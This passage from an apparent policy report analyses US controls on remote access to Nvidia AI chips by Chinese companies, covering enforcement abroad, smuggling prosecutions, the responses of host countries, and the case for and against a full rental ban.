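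Nvidia already has software that could do some of the checking. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers choose whether to install it, so a smuggler can leave it out, which is the main practical argument for a legal requirement. For the same reason, the tool is better evidence that location checks are feasible than that they would work against someone determined to defeat them.

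### Metering use and classifying the work

Cloud providers already measure how many machines each customer uses and for how long, because they charge for it. The Singapore company's order would come to about 4.4 million GPU-hours. To apply the remote access rule's limit, a provider needs only the number and type of chips serving Chinese companies, which are in its billing records. Providers can also use these measurements to check what customers say they are doing. A small company's chatbot should be busier at some hours than at others, so a provider would have reason to question a customer who claimed to run one but used 1,000 chips at full power day and night for three months.

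It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Training a large model usually keeps all of them busy at once, with heavy traffic between servers and regular pauses to save the model. Serving a model to the public needs less traffic between servers, and the load rises and falls with demand. A provider may be able to recognise these patterns from power use and network traffic without reading the customer's data.

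Researchers have published some tests of this idea. In 2022 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released labelled records of processor and memory use from the university's computing cluster, and early attempts to classify the jobs. The task was to identify which type of neural network a job was training, so it did not test whether a provider could tell training from serving. The cluster's users also had no reason to disguise their work, whereas a customer that expected monitoring could add useless calculations or run two kinds of job at once.

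Newer training methods have also made the distinction between training and ordinary use less clear. To train a reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1, a developer has the model write many answers and rewards the good ones. Writing these answers uses the chips in much the same way as serving customers, so a classifier could label much of the training as ordinary use.

This confusion matters less for the remote access rule, because BIS wants to restrict both training and running advanced models. Recognising recommender systems matters more, because they are exempt. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up users and products in enormous tables, so their pattern of memory use should differ from a language model's. If ByteDance starts choosing videos with something built like a language model, the patterns will be much more alike. A provider would then need to know what the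 model produces, and it can't learn that by measuring power use.

### Privacy

Customers have reasonable objections to these checks. A provider that collects passports and shareholder lists becomes a target for hackers. Records of when a company trains its models, and on how many chips, could be valuable to its competitors, which may include the provider. Privacy law in the customer's country may also restrict what a provider can give the US government. If American providers ask much more than others do, some lawful customers will go elsewhere.

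The simplest way to protect privacy is to check only large customers. Renting 333 B200s, the remote access limit, costs about $720,000 a month at $3 per chip per hour, so identity checks that began there would affect companies and hardly any private individuals. These checks would miss a customer that spread its chips across several providers. A lower threshold would catch more of these customers but require collecting more data. Providers could also keep the records themselves and release them only on a specific legal request, as they often do with other customer data.

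Another fear about location checks is that an American server that can locate a chip could also control it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A chip can send a signed reply to a timing message without letting anyone read its memory or switch it off, and independent experts could inspect the code to confirm this. But any code that responds to outside messages can contain mistakes. Buyers with secrets to protect often keep their machines off the internet, so inspectors would have to visit those sites.

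Monitoring the work itself is the most intrusive of these measures. Some of Nvidia's chips support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated so that even the server's owner can't read it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but the developer in Shanghai would want it too. The provider could still see how many chips a customer uses, for how many hours, and how much power they draw, which is enough to apply the limit once it knows who the customer is.

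## Enforcement outside the United States

The US government claims authority over Nvidia chips in a data centre in Osaka or Johor even if the operator has no office, staff or bank account in the United States, because the EAR apply to the goods wherever they are. The owner of a chip that is "subject to the EAR" needs US permission for certain transfers and changes of use, even if they bought it from a local dealer and have never dealt with an American company.

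### How US law follows a chip

A chip made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. The foreign direct product rules also apply the EAR to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American equipment. A B200 shipped from Taiwan to Osaka can therefore need the same licence as one shipped from California, although it never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security has used such rules for other goods too, and extended them in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

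BIS has enforced its claim to jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods against at least one company. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei with more than seven million hard drives, which it had made abroad with American equipment. But Seagate is run from California, so it would have had difficulty ignoring BIS.

Other governments have disputed the US claim to control goods in other countries. International law normally lets a state regulate activity on its territory and the conduct of its own citizens and companies, and this claim goes further. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that goods have no nationality. A Dutch court required Sensor Nederland, an American-owned firm, to fill an order despite the US ban, and Reagan lifted the measures that November.

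A Chinese customer could try something similar today. If the Osaka operator cancelled a rental because of the remote access rule, the customer could sue for breach of contract. A Japanese court might not accept a US regulation as an excuse, but it could not make Nvidia supply the operator's next order.

### Fines, prosecution and loss of supply

If the Osaka operator rented 5,000 B200s to a Chinese AI developer for a year without the required licence, the maximum administrative fine would be about $374,000 per violation (normally adjusted upward for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. At the prices Datasection paid and charged, the chips cost $270 million and a year's rent is about $131 million. The maximum would therefore be $540 million if BIS counted the value of the hardware, or $263 million if it counted only the rent. BIS treats the arrangement as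 a transfer of hardware, so it would probably argue for the larger figure.

BIS can bring its case before an administrative law judge even if the operator refuses to take part, but collecting a fine is harder. Foreign courts don't normally collect another government's fines, so an operator with no American assets could refuse to pay.

BIS can also refer a deliberate violation to the Justice Department. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of $1 million per violation, though a court can instead set the fine at twice what the offender gained. Prosecutors would first need to get the defendant to the United States, which has extradition treaties with Japan, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, but not with Indonesia. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Renting chips to a Chinese company isn't a crime in Japan,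 but lying to a supplier to obtain them may well be fraud there. An operator that was open about its customer would be harder to extradite than one that had lied.

The most useful penalty against a foreign operator is the loss of future supplies, which the United States can impose without a foreign court. BIS can put the operator on the Entity List or issue a denial order, which bars others from supplying it with anything subject to the EAR. A temporary order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed. In April 2018 BIS imposed a denial order on ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that relied on American parts. Within a month ZTE announced it had stopped its main operations, and it soon agreed to pay $1 billion to have the order lifted.

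Unlike ZTE, a data centre doesn't need new parts every day, so the 5,000 B200s would keep working after a listing, although repairs would become difficult. Once the contract ended, the operator's owners could also start another company, which BIS would have to find and list separately.

BIS also has to decide to act. Its agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not list the company until 17 months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the delay had little to do with a shortage of evidence or staff.

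### Officers, inspections and data centres

Congress gave BIS $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million. At Datasection's price, $235 million would buy about 4,350 B200s. The budget has to pay for writing rules and reviewing licences as well as enforcement, across all dual-use goods. In 2024 BIS had around 150 special agents, nearly all in the United States, and about a dozen officers abroad. In early 2025, one officer in Singapore was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia.

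These officers carry out end-use checks, visiting buyers to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS completed about 1,500 checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, on goods including machine tools and aircraft parts.

Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Thailand had 42 data centres in February, according to Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026). Visiting each of these 159 sites once would use more than a tenth of BIS's yearly checks. Many probably hold no advanced chips, and some aren't built yet, so BIS could choose the most suspicious sites and visit them more than once.

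Counting everything at a large site would take too long. Megaspeed's 136,000 or so imported chips would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers, and an officer who checked one a minute would need 35 working days. But an officer can check a random sample. If a tenth of the servers were missing, the chance that a sample of 50 would include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9^50 = 0.995

With 1 per cent missing, the chance of detection falls to about 40 per cent. A short visit can therefore detect large-scale smuggling quite reliably if the officer chooses which serial numbers to check and the machines are real. The second condition matters because American prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers set up thousands of dummy servers for auditors to count.

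### Prosecutions for smuggling

The Justice Department brought several large chip cases in 2025 and 2026. Singapore brought its own in February 2025. The values in the table are not fully comparable because some are for goods and others for payments.

| Case | Alleged value | Front companies and false papers | How it came to light, or what stopped it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | $390 million of servers | Buyers allegedly lied to suppliers about who would use the servers | An anonymous tip | Three men charged, February 2025 |
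| ALX Solutions, California | $28 million on one invoice | A supposed customer in Singapore | A US officer could not find the customer | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | $3.9 million in payments from China | An estate agency that sold no property | Agents stopped two later shipments | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Straw buyers and a false brand name | Authorities detained some of the goods | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged by December 2025 |
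| Supermicro employees, New York | $2.5 billion of servers | A South-East Asian company and dummy servers | Not explained in the charges | Three men charged, March 2026 |

The California case shows how useful a single officer abroad can be. ALX told its supplier that a shipment of H100s was for a company in Singapore. The American officer in Singapore could not confirm that the chips had arrived and found no such company at the address. Prosecutors also noticed that ALX sent goods to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but received payments from Hong Kong and mainland China.

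None of these fronts was very sophisticated. Janford Realtor allegedly exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in two batches before agents stopped it from sending newer ones. In Operation Gatekeeper, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company, "Sandkyan", and described the chips as ordinary computer parts. Alan Hsu, the Texan who pleaded guilty, had received more than $50 million that originated in China. The Justice Department announced the operation on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The new policy didn't make the defendants' exports lawful, because they had no licence, but prosecutors were left in an awkward position if they stressed how dangerous the chips were.

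The Supermicro case is much larger. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager and a contractor of selling servers to a South-East Asian company that passed many of them on to China. About $510 million worth allegedly went there within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the men used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers. They did not charge Supermicro itself.

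Singapore charged its defendants with fraud because it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Prosecutors have to prove that the men deceived the server makers, Dell and Supermicro, about the end user. Whether the servers reached China is a separate question. This approach works well when a supplier asks who the end user is and gets a false answer, but there may be no lie to prosecute if the supplier never asks.

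These cases show how some smugglers work, and any convictions set a minimum for the amount smuggled, but the cases are a poor guide to the total. The Supermicro case makes up about four-fifths of the value in the table, so finding or missing one more network of that size would greatly change the table's total. The cases also over-represent smugglers whom American agents can easily reach. Four of the five involve defendants or companies in the United States. A broker who bought servers in Taiwan, sent them to Malaysia and sold them to China might never use an American port or bank.

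A rise in prosecutions doesn't show that smuggling is rising. BIS may have assigned more agents to chip cases, or cases that began in 2023 may only now have reached court. The prosecutions also don't show how common hidden rentals are, because ordinary commercial rentals to Chinese companies were legal until November 2026.

### Why a rental leaves less evidence

A smuggled server leaves records in several places. The exporter files a customs declaration, the airline issues a waybill, and the importing country records the arrival. If the server then goes to China, somebody has to falsify at least one of these documents, which can be checked against the others. The server will also be missing from where it should be. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers.

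When a provider rents a server to a Chinese company, the server's customs papers can all be accurate. An inspector finds it in the right rack with the right serial number, and once the rental ends, nothing about the chip shows who used it. The evidence of the rental is a contract, invoices and login records, all held by companies that profit from it. Many providers delete detailed network logs after a few months to save storage. Bank payments are also evidence, but US investigators would often need a foreign government's help to trace them.

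Employees who know the customer's real name may therefore be the best source. A tip started the Singapore case. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two US senators introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. An engineer who supports a Chinese customer every day could report what an inspector can't see. But testifying against an employer in a small industry is risky, and most of these engineers live outside the United States.

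### Malaysia's missing list of importers

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for US AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, and companies must notify the government at least 30 days ahead. This helps against smuggling, because smugglers who move chips without a permit break Malaysian law as well as American law. The rule doesn't affect servers that stay in Malaysia and are rented to Chinese companies.

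The government also can't tell from the permit which chips have come in. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked parliament how the United States could expect Malaysia to enforce its rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He has asked Washington for the importers' names. Malaysian customs must have declarations for the servers, but the usual trade category includes both AI servers and ordinary ones.

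The new US licence requirement should make such a list easier to compile, because BIS will receive applications that name the buyers. US law generally keeps those applications confidential unless the Commerce Department decides that releasing them is in the national interest. BIS would have good reason to release the names, because without them Malaysia can't look for servers that arrived and then disappeared.

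Malaysia has acted faster against companies that BIS has named. It ordered the operators of its 117 approved projects not to host the seven companies blacklisted in the Megaspeed case, lease them capacity or do other business with them. That goes further than the Entity List, which restricts supplying goods to a listed company but doesn't generally stop a foreign landlord from housing servers the company already has. A host government can shut those servers down by having the landlord cut the power, which BIS can't do directly.

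It is less clear how far Malaysia will go against other Chinese customers. Johari told operators to comply with the US rules but said in November that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts US conditions on American companies that make chips in Malaysia but rejects similar limits on Chinese investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His remarks were about manufacturing, so they don't show what Malaysia would do if a data centre rented B200s to a Chinese company without a licence.

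### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Singapore offers to help American officials carry out checks, as it did at Megaspeed, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has promised action against companies that use Singapore to evade other countries' controls. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. Sellers shipped most of the chips directly to other countries, although the buyers were in Singapore. Inspecting Singapore's data centres would therefore miss most of the chips that its companies buy. But the companies' contracts and payments are in Singapore, so its police are unusually useful to an investigation.

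Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, asked data centres to know their customers and "what they are using computing resources for". Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) calls the second duty "Know Your Customer's Workload". This duty is more ambitious than checking names, and is hard for providers to carry out when a customer rents whole machines. Hafid also reassured the public that most AI services, including recommender systems, fall outside the US rule. This is only partly right, because the exemption for recommender systems does not cover the licence requirement for Indonesia. On 1 December the United States offered to cooperate with Indonesia on secure exports, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026).

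Thai officials expect little damage from US chip export controls. The country's investment board argues that its approved projects are transparent and that the main digital investors are American, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). The central bank also expects a limited effect if businesses can meet US requirements. The government noted that only 0.7 per cent of Thailand's chip imports come from the United States, but this is weaker reassurance, because an Nvidia chip that arrives from Taiwan is subject to the same US rules and isn't counted as an American import.

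BIS did not explain why it included Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is the very large data centre TikTok has planned at the north-eastern port of Pecém. If so, the five-country requirement targets future Chinese demand as well as countries with a record of smuggling. The recommender exemption would not cover chips for the site, for the same reason as in Indonesia.

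All five governments risk US penalties if they do nothing. BIS is monitoring countries that "tolerate evasion" and threatens to lower their status in the export control system, which could affect far more goods than chips. It may also restrict imports from them or blacklist the companies involved. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, The News International reports, so an import restriction could cost it more than losing some data centres. The rule doesn't define "tolerate", so a government that bans evasion but rarely investigates it might or might not qualify. BIS would have a stronger case for penalising Malaysia if it had first shared the names that Malaysia has asked for.

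Nvidia may already have done more than the rule requires. In late November Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers told customers in all the listed countries except Brazil that Nvidia had blocked delivery of their servers, according to a *Financial Times* report that Antara News cites. The rule would have let these customers apply for licences. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, but it shows that a supplier can quickly cut off four countries without help from their governments.

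### Whether the business will move

A Chinese company gains little by openly moving a large rental from Malaysia to Japan or India, because the remote access rule applies in every country. Moving helps mainly if the supplier doesn't know who the customer is. In Malaysia, BIS can now examine any order from a non-American company before the chips leave. In Japan, India or the Philippines, BIS normally sees an order only if the supplier knows about a prohibited user and applies for a licence. Smugglers and Chinese customers who hide their identity therefore have a reason to prefer countries outside the five.

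Lawful businesses have a reason to move too. A Malaysian cloud company that serves only local hospitals may wait months for a licence, while a competitor in Japan can receive chips without one. Data-centre investors have responded to such differences before. After Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save land and electricity, much of the demand moved across the strait to Johor.

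That shift took years, because large clusters need buildings and power. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would need about 64 megawatts before cooling, based on the power rating of Nvidia's eight-chip server. Indonesia's data centres had a total capacity of 580 megawatts in July (Lempp, 2026, *Govt eyes Nvidia investment to increase data center capacity*). A few hundred chips can go into spare space in Osaka next month, but a cluster the size of ByteDance's would take up a large part of a smaller country's capacity. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and the owners can't move those buildings to another country.

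Some business may stay in the same country but move to different providers. An industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to gain customers in Thailand because of the exemption for American companies. This would improve enforcement, since American courts can reach their parent companies. The same source thinks Chinese cloud companies in Thailand may turn to Chinese chips, which the US doesn't control unless their makers used American technology in a way that BIS's rules cover.

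The effect on South-East Asia as a whole depends on how much of its data-centre capacity serves Chinese companies. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share at between 32 and 63 per cent. This wide range suggests that the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a link. A data centre with a Chinese investor but no Chinese AI customers has less reason to move than one built for ByteDance. BIS can add countries to the licence requirement if chips start flowing somewhere new, but its officers would then have to look for machines that had already arrived.

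## Arguments for and against a full ban

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using a chip remotely and possessing it, according to Rogelberg's *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (2026). He was defending rental, which he called "a feature of the last policy". Supporters of a ban also equate remote use with possession. According to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), their main argument is that it is inconsistent for a government to refuse to sell China a chip but let China use it over a network. However, a government that allowed both would be just as consistent as one that banned both.

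A full ban would stop Chinese companies from buying or renting controlled AI chips anywhere. The usual argument for it combines four claims: that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese developers back, that renting chips gives them much of the computing power that sales controls deny them, that the models they train could help China's military or intelligence services, and that a ban would do the United States and its allies more good than harm.

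### Whether a shortage of chips holds China back

Chinese executives have provided some of the best evidence for the first claim. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips. A vice-president of Tencent's cloud unit described limited computing resources as its most severe problem in developing AI, according to a letter to the Senate from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Executives may exaggerate shortages to excuse weak results or win subsidies. Still, one company flew four engineers to Malaysia with 60 hard drives, which it probably would not have done if it had enough good chips at home.

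*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China can have far fewer chips than the United States and still train leading models. A developer needs enough chips for one large training run, and China could provide them by concentrating its supply. CSIS put the largest American runs at about 100,000 chips and thought China might keep pace until runs reached 300,000 or 500,000 chips. If current trends continue, however, it expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030. Concentrating the supply also leaves fewer chips for other developers, experiments and serving customers.

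A Chinese model released in June 2026 may match Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity, and its developer reportedly trained it on Chinese chips. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* concludes from this that controls on American chips can't solve the problem. If the model was trained on Chinese chips, a ban can't keep China from training strong models. It could still delay them, raise their cost or reduce their number, because one such model doesn't show that Chinese factories can supply every developer.

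### How much rental adds

If Chinese companies rent as many as the 670,000 H100-equivalents that IAPS cites, losing all of them would cut the companies' total computing power by three-eighths.

Tan doubts that individual renters are a serious concern. He writes that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adapt a leading model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. Whether they are too few depends on the model. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, the chips could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek V3 in about three weeks, but a run of 10^26 operations would take them about 18 months. Tan's argument is weaker for Tencent and ByteDance, whose clusters are much larger.

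Some rented chips may have little to do with developing AI models. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimates that 13 per cent of China's remote access comes from data centres in the United States, Rogelberg reports. It attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business, so some of those chips may be running TikTok.

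A ban would also reduce Chinese companies' computing power by less than the total they rent if they found other ways to get chips. Banning only rentals outside the United States would encourage them to rent there instead, so Tan favours banning both at once. Konstantin Pilz, a co-author of the Center's estimate, expects smugglers to shift towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

### Military and intelligence use

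Chris McGuire, the former official, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network are among those who signed the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation supporting the Remote Access Security Act. The signatories cite a Georgetown University study of thousands of the Chinese military's AI contracts, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. They also cite a senior US official's accusation that DeepSeek had willingly supported military and intelligence work, and a report that iFlytek, which is under US sanctions over human rights, had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

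This evidence shows that China's military buys AI from civilian companies and that a sanctioned company rented chips, but it doesn't connect a particular military system to a model trained on rented chips. Jensen Huang argued in 2025 that China's military would avoid American technology because the US government could cut off access. That risk is a good reason not to run weapons on rented servers abroad, but a weaker reason not to train models on them, since a finished model can run on Chinese chips in China.

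The Chinese military may not need to rent chips. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had built a tool on Llama, a model Meta had published for anyone to download, and they can do the same with Chinese models. A ban would therefore affect them mostly by delaying the best models that Chinese companies release. That delay could matter a lot for a general skill such as finding software flaws, but a program that spots ships in satellite images needs so few chips that a ban would hardly affect it.

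Some supporters also want a ban to protect American AI companies from Chinese competitors, but it would do so only partly. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, an American or Malaysian firm can run it for its own customers without giving any Chinese company access to a chip.

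### What Chinese chips can replace

Huang and other opponents argue that tighter controls speed up China's effort to make its own chips. How quickly those chips could replace rented ones depends largely on how many China can make. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the January 2026 sales policy could let in up to a million chips, mostly H200s. Adjusted for computing power, that was about four times what China could make that year, which implies domestic output of around 250,000 H200-equivalents. At that rate, replacing 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would take all of China's output for more than two and a half years. If output doubled in 2027, that year's chips could replace about three-quarters of the rented capacity, but only if none were used for anything else.

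Chinese chips are also expensive to make. According to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent. SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's, so SMIC would need about three silicon wafers to get as many working chips of the same size as TSMC gets from one.

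Chinese AI chips can also be difficult to use. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek was still serving most of its users on Western hardware when the article appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology says the H200 has more mature software and better networking than Chinese rivals such as Huawei's Ascend chips.

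A ban would send some customers to Huawei, giving it more revenue and more feedback from customers' engineers about faults in its chips. But as long as Huawei can't make enough chips, extra demand will raise prices faster than production. Beijing is also promoting domestic chips regardless of US policy, as China's restrictions on H200 imports show. A ban might speed up that effort, but it wouldn't be the main cause.

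Rhodium Group compares two US policies up to 2030. In the first, the US makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent AI chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, the US enforces controls on chip rental and smuggling and ends the H200 licences.

| China's chip production | US lead in 2030 under the first policy | US lead in 2030 under the second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times China's computing power | 17 times |
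| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would leave Chinese companies with about 70 per cent less computing power if China's chip production grows slowly, but only 40 per cent less if it grows quickly. The ban therefore becomes less valuable as China's factories improve. These projections assume that enforcement works and that total American computing power is the same under both policies.

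The two sides also disagree about the value of a temporary lead. Anthropic and its allies on export controls believe that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, so a lead of even a few months could be decisive. They therefore think a ban is most valuable in the next few years, when Chinese chips are least able to replace American ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects more gradual progress, in which case China's independence from American suppliers matters more. Anthropic and Nvidia both have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

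### Whether access keeps China dependent

Nvidia argues that customers who use its chips become tied to American technology. Engineers have a good reason to keep using its programming software, CUDA, because rewriting programs for another company's chips takes time. In September 2025, CNAS accepted that this has some effect but judged that selling chips to China was unlikely to create lasting dependence. Just Security notes that Huawei is investing in ways to run CUDA on other chips. Renting raises the same problem, because a company can write programs on rented Nvidia chips and later adapt them for Huawei's.

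A separate risk is that the United States loses other countries as customers. An opinion piece in DC Journal warns that Huawei will take over South-East Asia's cloud market if American rules drive customers away. Tan argues more cautiously that customer checks raise costs, so data centres may come to prefer Chinese equipment. He adds that Chinese suppliers are very short of AI chips to export, so Huawei can't fill many data centres in Malaysia soon. The risk grows if the rules are still driving customers away when that shortage ends.

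### Watching rented chips and switching them off

A provider can end a rental at any time. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) recommends renting to keep the American lead in AI chips, and Just Security argues that renting gives more lasting leverage than selling. DC Journal adds that providers can verify users, log their activity and cut off those who break the rules.

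Letting Chinese companies rent chips could also help American intelligence agencies. US surveillance law lets the agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, which might reveal how advanced Chinese developers are. But Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries because they want to avoid this surveillance. If so, the agencies would be least likely to get information about the companies that interest them most. Cloud providers also generally say that they don't monitor what their customers run.

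There seems to be no public case of a provider finding that a Chinese customer was using rented AI chips for military work and cutting that customer off. Secret cases are possible, but iFlytek's reported use of Nvidia chips suggests that providers missed or ignored even a customer on a public blacklist. Stanciuc reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security began mapping legal rentals only after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, so the US government probably didn't have complete information about these rentals before the summer of 2026.

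Cloud providers can cut off a customer when they want to. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the military was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft confirmed parts of the story from its own business records, without reading the customer's data. The case supports the claim that providers can end access quickly, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring works, because journalists found the misuse first.

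Cutting off access also can't undo training that has already finished. It works better against a company that needs foreign chips every day to serve its users.

Tan describes a ban as something Washington can use only once, so it might do better to wait until Chinese AI becomes more threatening. Washington can reverse a control, as it did with its brief halt on H20 sales, and could use the same one again. Tan is still partly right, because Chinese companies learn from each use to prepare for the next. But if AI is advancing fast, a government that waits for clear evidence of a threat may act after the important models already exist.

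### Lost business and retaliation

How much a ban would cost Nvidia depends on whether other customers want the chips. The January sales policy requires exporters to certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones, which would be pointless if chips were plentiful. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell a server meant for a Chinese tenant to another customer, perhaps at a lower price. If the AI boom slows, the lost Chinese demand will be harder to replace.

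Host countries have more to lose, since a Malaysian landlord can't move a building designed for ByteDance. Tan expects them to object to American rules that cost them revenue and apply to data centres on their own soil. CNAS had already warned in July 2025 that worries about relying on American technology could lead traditional partners to look for computing power elsewhere.

The most serious drawback of a full ban is that China may retaliate, and it has shown that retaliation can work. In September 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended US restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries. Partly in response to the rule and partly because of American tariffs, Beijing announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. The two governments then suspended the rule and the export controls for a year. According to Tan, China makes 93 per cent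 of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said earlier that year that the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to China to restart shipments of such materials.

Supporters can reply that if the United States drops every control that China might retaliate against, Beijing will in effect decide American export policy. That is a fair point, but magnets would still be hard to find if China withheld them. A ban would be safer once the United States and its allies had other suppliers, but building the necessary mines and factories takes years.

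### The first three weeks of the remote access rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 gives some early evidence about these costs. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule took effect, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about ten times the value of Datasection's contracts with Tencent, and enough to rent about 155,000 B200s for three years at the price Datasection charged. Bloomberg had reported on 25 November that billions of dollars of data-centre deals had stalled, according to SnipVote's *Billions in Data Center Deals Grind to Halt After Chip Curbs* (2026).

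The $12.58 billion figure doesn't separate delays from cancellations. A delayed project may go ahead once it has a licence or finds a customer outside China. The rule's licence requirement for five countries also affects companies with no Chinese customers, and Nvidia's reported halt on server deliveries to four of those countries went further than the rule required. Some of the total may therefore be unrelated to Chinese tenants.

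According to Nanos and colleagues, data-centre operators with Chinese customers reportedly want to resell their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have paused financing for such projects. If the operators find buyers, they will recover much of their money and the chips will go to other customers. Some of those buyers may be smugglers, so a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies could make diversion worse for a while.

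SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models in China and use foreign data centres mainly to serve customers. This would make sense, because customers abroad get faster answers from nearby servers, while training can happen anywhere with enough chips. But the rule restricts both training and serving, so serving customers from a large cluster in Japan would still require a licence. SemiAnalysis also forecasts that large Chinese cloud companies will double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029, so it evidently doesn't expect the rule to end this leasing.

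By 9 December, no large Chinese laboratory appeared to have announced moving a training run to China because of the rule, and Beijing did not appear to have retaliated on the scale of its 2025 rare-earth controls. Three weeks is too short to conclude much from either, especially as existing rentals can continue without a licence until February 2027. Until then, laboratories have good reason to keep using the chips and say little about their plans.

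### Selling H200s while restricting their rental

Tencent has US approval to buy 150,000 H200s for use in China. If it wanted to rent 1,000 of the same chips in Osaka, the data centre's supplier would need a licence. The approved purchase is nearly 200 times the number of chips Tencent could rent without one. Chips sold into China would be permanently outside US control, whereas a Japanese owner would keep the chips in Osaka and could disconnect them.

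One defence of the ban is that Chinese companies mostly rented Blackwells, which the United States won't sell them. That explains why it would restrict Blackwell rentals, but not why the rule also covers H200s. Tan, writing before the rule, offers a better explanation: closing the rental route makes China more dependent on the chips that Washington chooses to license, which gives Washington more leverage in negotiations. Beijing has weakened this argument by keeping most of the approved H200s out of the mainland, because Washington gains little leverage from offering licences that Beijing doesn't want.

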